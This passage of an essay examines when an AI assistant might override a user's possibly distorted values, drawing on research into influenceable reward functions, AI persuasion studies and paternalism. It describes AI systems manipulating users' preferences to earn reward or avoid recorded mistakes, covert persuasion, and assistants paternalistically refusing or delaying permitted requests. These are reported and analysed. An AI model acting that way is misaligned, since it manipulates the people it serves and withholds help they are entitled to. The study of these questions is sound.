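| Asks a further question, overrides where it confirms the doubt, follows the rest | 49 |

The last row holds only if the further question makes different mistakes from the test. If both are biased against traditional values, the question might wrongly confirm 45 of the 90 sound values as malformed, instead of 9. Only 55% of the confirmed values would then be malformed, so the assistant should go back to following them.

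The calculation also assumes that overriding a malformed value does no harm. But the assistant could know that Marta's wish is malformed without knowing what to replace it with. If its replacements do half a unit of harm on average, the threshold rises from 75% to 86%, and asking the further question makes the assistant only just confident enough to override her wish.

### Why nobody can agree on the numbers

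The result is very sensitive to the base rate, the share of all reported values that are malformed. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the same test would flag 210 malformed values and 70 sound ones, so exactly 75% of the flagged values would be malformed, which is the threshold. If it were 1%, only about 7% of the flagged values would be malformed. Surveys can't settle the base rate, because it depends on how "malformed" is defined. Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences would probably count many more values as malformed than a test for covert influence would. The test's error rates are also guesses, since nobody has validated such a test.

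People disagree just as much about how bad each mistake is. Someone who cares most that Marta runs her own life might say that overriding a sound value is ten times as bad as following a malformed one, which raises the threshold to 91%. Someone who worries that she will have no home at sixty might instead say that following a malformed value is twice as bad as overriding a sound one. The threshold would then be 33%, and the assistant should override every value the test flags.

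Letting Marta judge how bad each outcome would be doesn't solve the problem, because her childhood may have distorted how much she minds other people deciding for her. If she says she wouldn't mind much, the assistant can't use her answer to justify overriding her without relying on the value it doubts.

### Serving values that a system can change

So far we have assumed that Marta's values stay fixed while the assistant decides how to act on them. In practice, its response may change them, and this creates a bad incentive. Suppose its designers count an override as a mistake only if the person still objects a month later. The assistant can then avoid a recorded mistake either by being right about Marta or by talking her out of objecting.

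Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which actions change the state of the world and one fixed reward function scores the results. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one reward function and bad under another.

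In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure scores +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self.

Suppose we score each step by what Bob wants at the time, and count doing nothing as 0. Over H steps, constant exposure earns

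−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

So exposing Bob scores higher than not exposing him once the system plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly use this kind of scoring.

If the system scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, it will leave him alone if he starts as his ordinary self. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he ever recovers. Following Marta's first report forever carries the same danger. Scoring by what Bob wants at the end is worse, because the system can choose which preferences he ends up with, and so how its actions are scored.

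Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find problems with all of them. Their most cautious proposal allows a course of action only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. That rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out most other things, and in many settings the system could only do nothing.

The same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose Ruth's first morning at the corner shop scores −100 because she dreads it, and every later morning scores +100 because she enjoys it. The mathematics is the same as for Bob, yet many people would want the assistant to encourage her. The scores can't distinguish the acceptable change from the unacceptable one, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

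### How far an AI can move people

An incentive to change people's values matters more if AI systems are good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to prepare and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

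The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers later limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, but they tried to do so by providing information. An assistant meant only to inform Marta might therefore influence her more than its designers intended if it gave a long, well-sourced answer about property and divorce. It would be safer to give her a few important facts and let her ask for more.

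Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by a tiny but statistically significant 0.034 standard deviations. Their support for a specific proposal had moved by about 1 percentage point, which on its own could be due to chance. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and support for the proposal by 21 points.

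Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject mentioned. But even among those who did see it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also noticed a difference, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly sees no evidence that the strong effects found in studies have appeared outside them.

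These results are reassuring about passing remarks on politics, but less so about an assistant that Marta consults on her marriage, because she would bring up the subject herself. Earlier in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present it favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. People may hold on to a view of their own marriage more firmly than to a view of social media, but none of these experiments tested that.

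Marta may also be unusually easy to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion with a language model, which some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading it. Marta argues with hardly anyone, so her agreement would be poor evidence that the assistant was right.

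Even asking again may do harm. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that such conversations could make people more confident. If something similar holds for personal values, an assistant that kept asking Anselm whether he was happy as a monk might create a doubt and then treat it as confirmation.

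In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. An assistant that secretly steered Marta towards independence would be manipulating her. Her new value would also have the fault Colburn finds in the fox's, since she might hold it only as long as she didn't know where it came from.

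### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose rules for how they may do so. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including when somebody asks about them. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

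- **Inner coherence:** it should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of the course of events when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual errors behind a preference worse, and may help to correct them.
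- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these lead to sensible advice. An assistant may correct Ruth's belief that her family would lose its housing if she earned something, because that belief is a factual error. It isn't allowed to treat her opinion of working mothers as an error, since the rule excludes moral disagreement. If it can't tell whether Marta really wants to give up her half of the house, it can keep her options open by suggesting that she wait.

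Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the difference at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Each Δ(t) must stay below one limit, and their sum over the whole period must stay below another. Suppose Marta's wish for a say in decisions would stay at 0.20 on some scale if the assistant did nothing, but rises to 0.23 after a conversation and stays there. Δ(t) is then 0.03 every month, so the sum reaches a limit of 0.15 after five months, even if the assistant never mentions the subject again. The rule counts a lasting change against the assistant every month, even if Marta has long since adopted it as her own.

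The baseline causes a bigger problem. If Marta would go on deferring without the assistant, her deference becomes the standard under the rule, and any move away from it counts as influence to limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention. But they don't say how to recognise these cases, which include the ones where an assistant most needs guidance.

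Reflective endorsement has a related weakness, because it relies on the person's preferences at the end of the period. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of how he became one. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent that, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to set it, how to measure distance and which baseline to use. They offer the framework as a starting point and haven't tested it on people.

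### Following norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system follow standards suited to its social role instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. They point out that chatbot developers already do something like this, because raters usually judge answers against standards such as helpfulness, not by what they themselves want from life.

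For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It puts their values ahead of their momentary requests when the two conflict, and lets those values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also refuses to harm other people. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information about how to help.

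This would make Marta's case easier. People might agree on a norm that whenever a user wants to give a major asset to someone they live with, the assistant should explain the consequences, suggest independent legal advice and propose a short wait. The norm would apply to everyone, so the assistant wouldn't have to decide whether Marta's wish is malformed, and nobody would face a humiliating test. If 1,000 people made such requests and each lost 0.02 on the earlier scale by going through the procedure, the total loss would be 20. The procedure would be worthwhile if it led more than 20 of the 100 people with malformed values to change their decision. People who disagree about how husbands and wives should divide decisions could probably still accept it.

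But the people who agree on the norms also have values shaped by their histories. Ruth's town might decide that a good assistant encourages mothers to stay at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive, and that if most raters don't notice some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will probably cause harm. They suggest, among other things, giving more weight to those most directly affected, which in Marta's case would mean women who defer to their husbands. If these women are left out of the negotiation, other people will again be deciding for them, but if they take part, some may argue for the same deference that made their judgement seem doubtful.

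When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would hypothetically agree on. This raises the same difficulties as idealised values, because someone has to decide how informed and how free from fear the imagined negotiators are. They also want AI goals and standards to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, but this doesn't settle whether Marta's objection is reasonable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination should define flourishing, but doesn't answer.

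So the proposal mostly moves the problem to the people who agree on the norms. That is still an improvement, because Marta, her neighbours and her critics can all read a public rule about gifts of property and try to change it, which they can't do with a hidden estimate that her value is 44% likely to be malformed. The proposal works best for rules about how an assistant should behave, such as telling the truth and not rushing people. It helps less when the assistant has to decide whether to do what someone has asked, because people may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the value.

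### Paternalism

Overriding people for their own good may repeat the treatment that malformed their values. Marta learned as a child that someone stronger would decide and that it was dangerous to object. If the assistant blocks the transfer because it knows better, it teaches her the same lesson, even if it is right about the house. She might start deferring to the assistant as she defers to her husband, and its designers could mistake her deference for success.

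The scale of these systems makes this worse. With a million reported values and the same error rates, the test would wrongly flag 90,000 sound ones. The mistakes would probably also affect some groups more than others. An assistant that underestimates tradition, as the model in Yun and colleagues' study did, would interfere most with religious and conservative people, who could fairly complain that a company was correcting their way of life.

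But deferring isn't neutral. If the assistant accepts every plan Marta's husband makes, it automates her habit of giving way. After a year it has a record of hundreds of accepted plans, which all seem to confirm that she likes things this way. In simulations, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found that populations did worse when AI systems were more strongly anchored to people's past preferences, although faster updating could offset some of the harm. The paper also notes that a system that learns only from the past gives no weight to the person someone may become.

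Defenders of intervention can add that societies already shape preferences deliberately. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Few people think a doctor should stay silent because a patient likes cigarettes. But these examples support informing and encouraging people much more than overriding them. The institutions involved also usually answer to a public that can change what they do.

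One useful test is whether a response leaves the person with more options or fewer. Telling Marta she could get her own lawyer adds an option and removes none. Refusing to draft the papers removes one, though the loss is small if she can easily get them elsewhere. Simply drafting them may help her give up something she can't recover, so the case for delay is strongest when a step is irreversible.

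The delay has to end at some point. Anselm also gave away everything he owned, and waiting a month would have done him little harm, but a rule that stopped him altogether would have denied him the life he chose. The assistant should also consider whether Marta is free to speak. If her husband is standing over her as she types, the request may be a misreport, and she may want the assistant to hold off.

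Suppose Marta has heard the consequences, seen her own lawyer in private and waited a month, and she still wants to sign. The assistant may still suspect that she is afraid. Under the earlier assumptions about how bad each mistake would be, it should refuse only if it is more than 75% sure that her wish is malformed, and by now it has used most of the honest ways of finding out. It can tell her once more that it thinks this is a mistake, and then prepare the papers.
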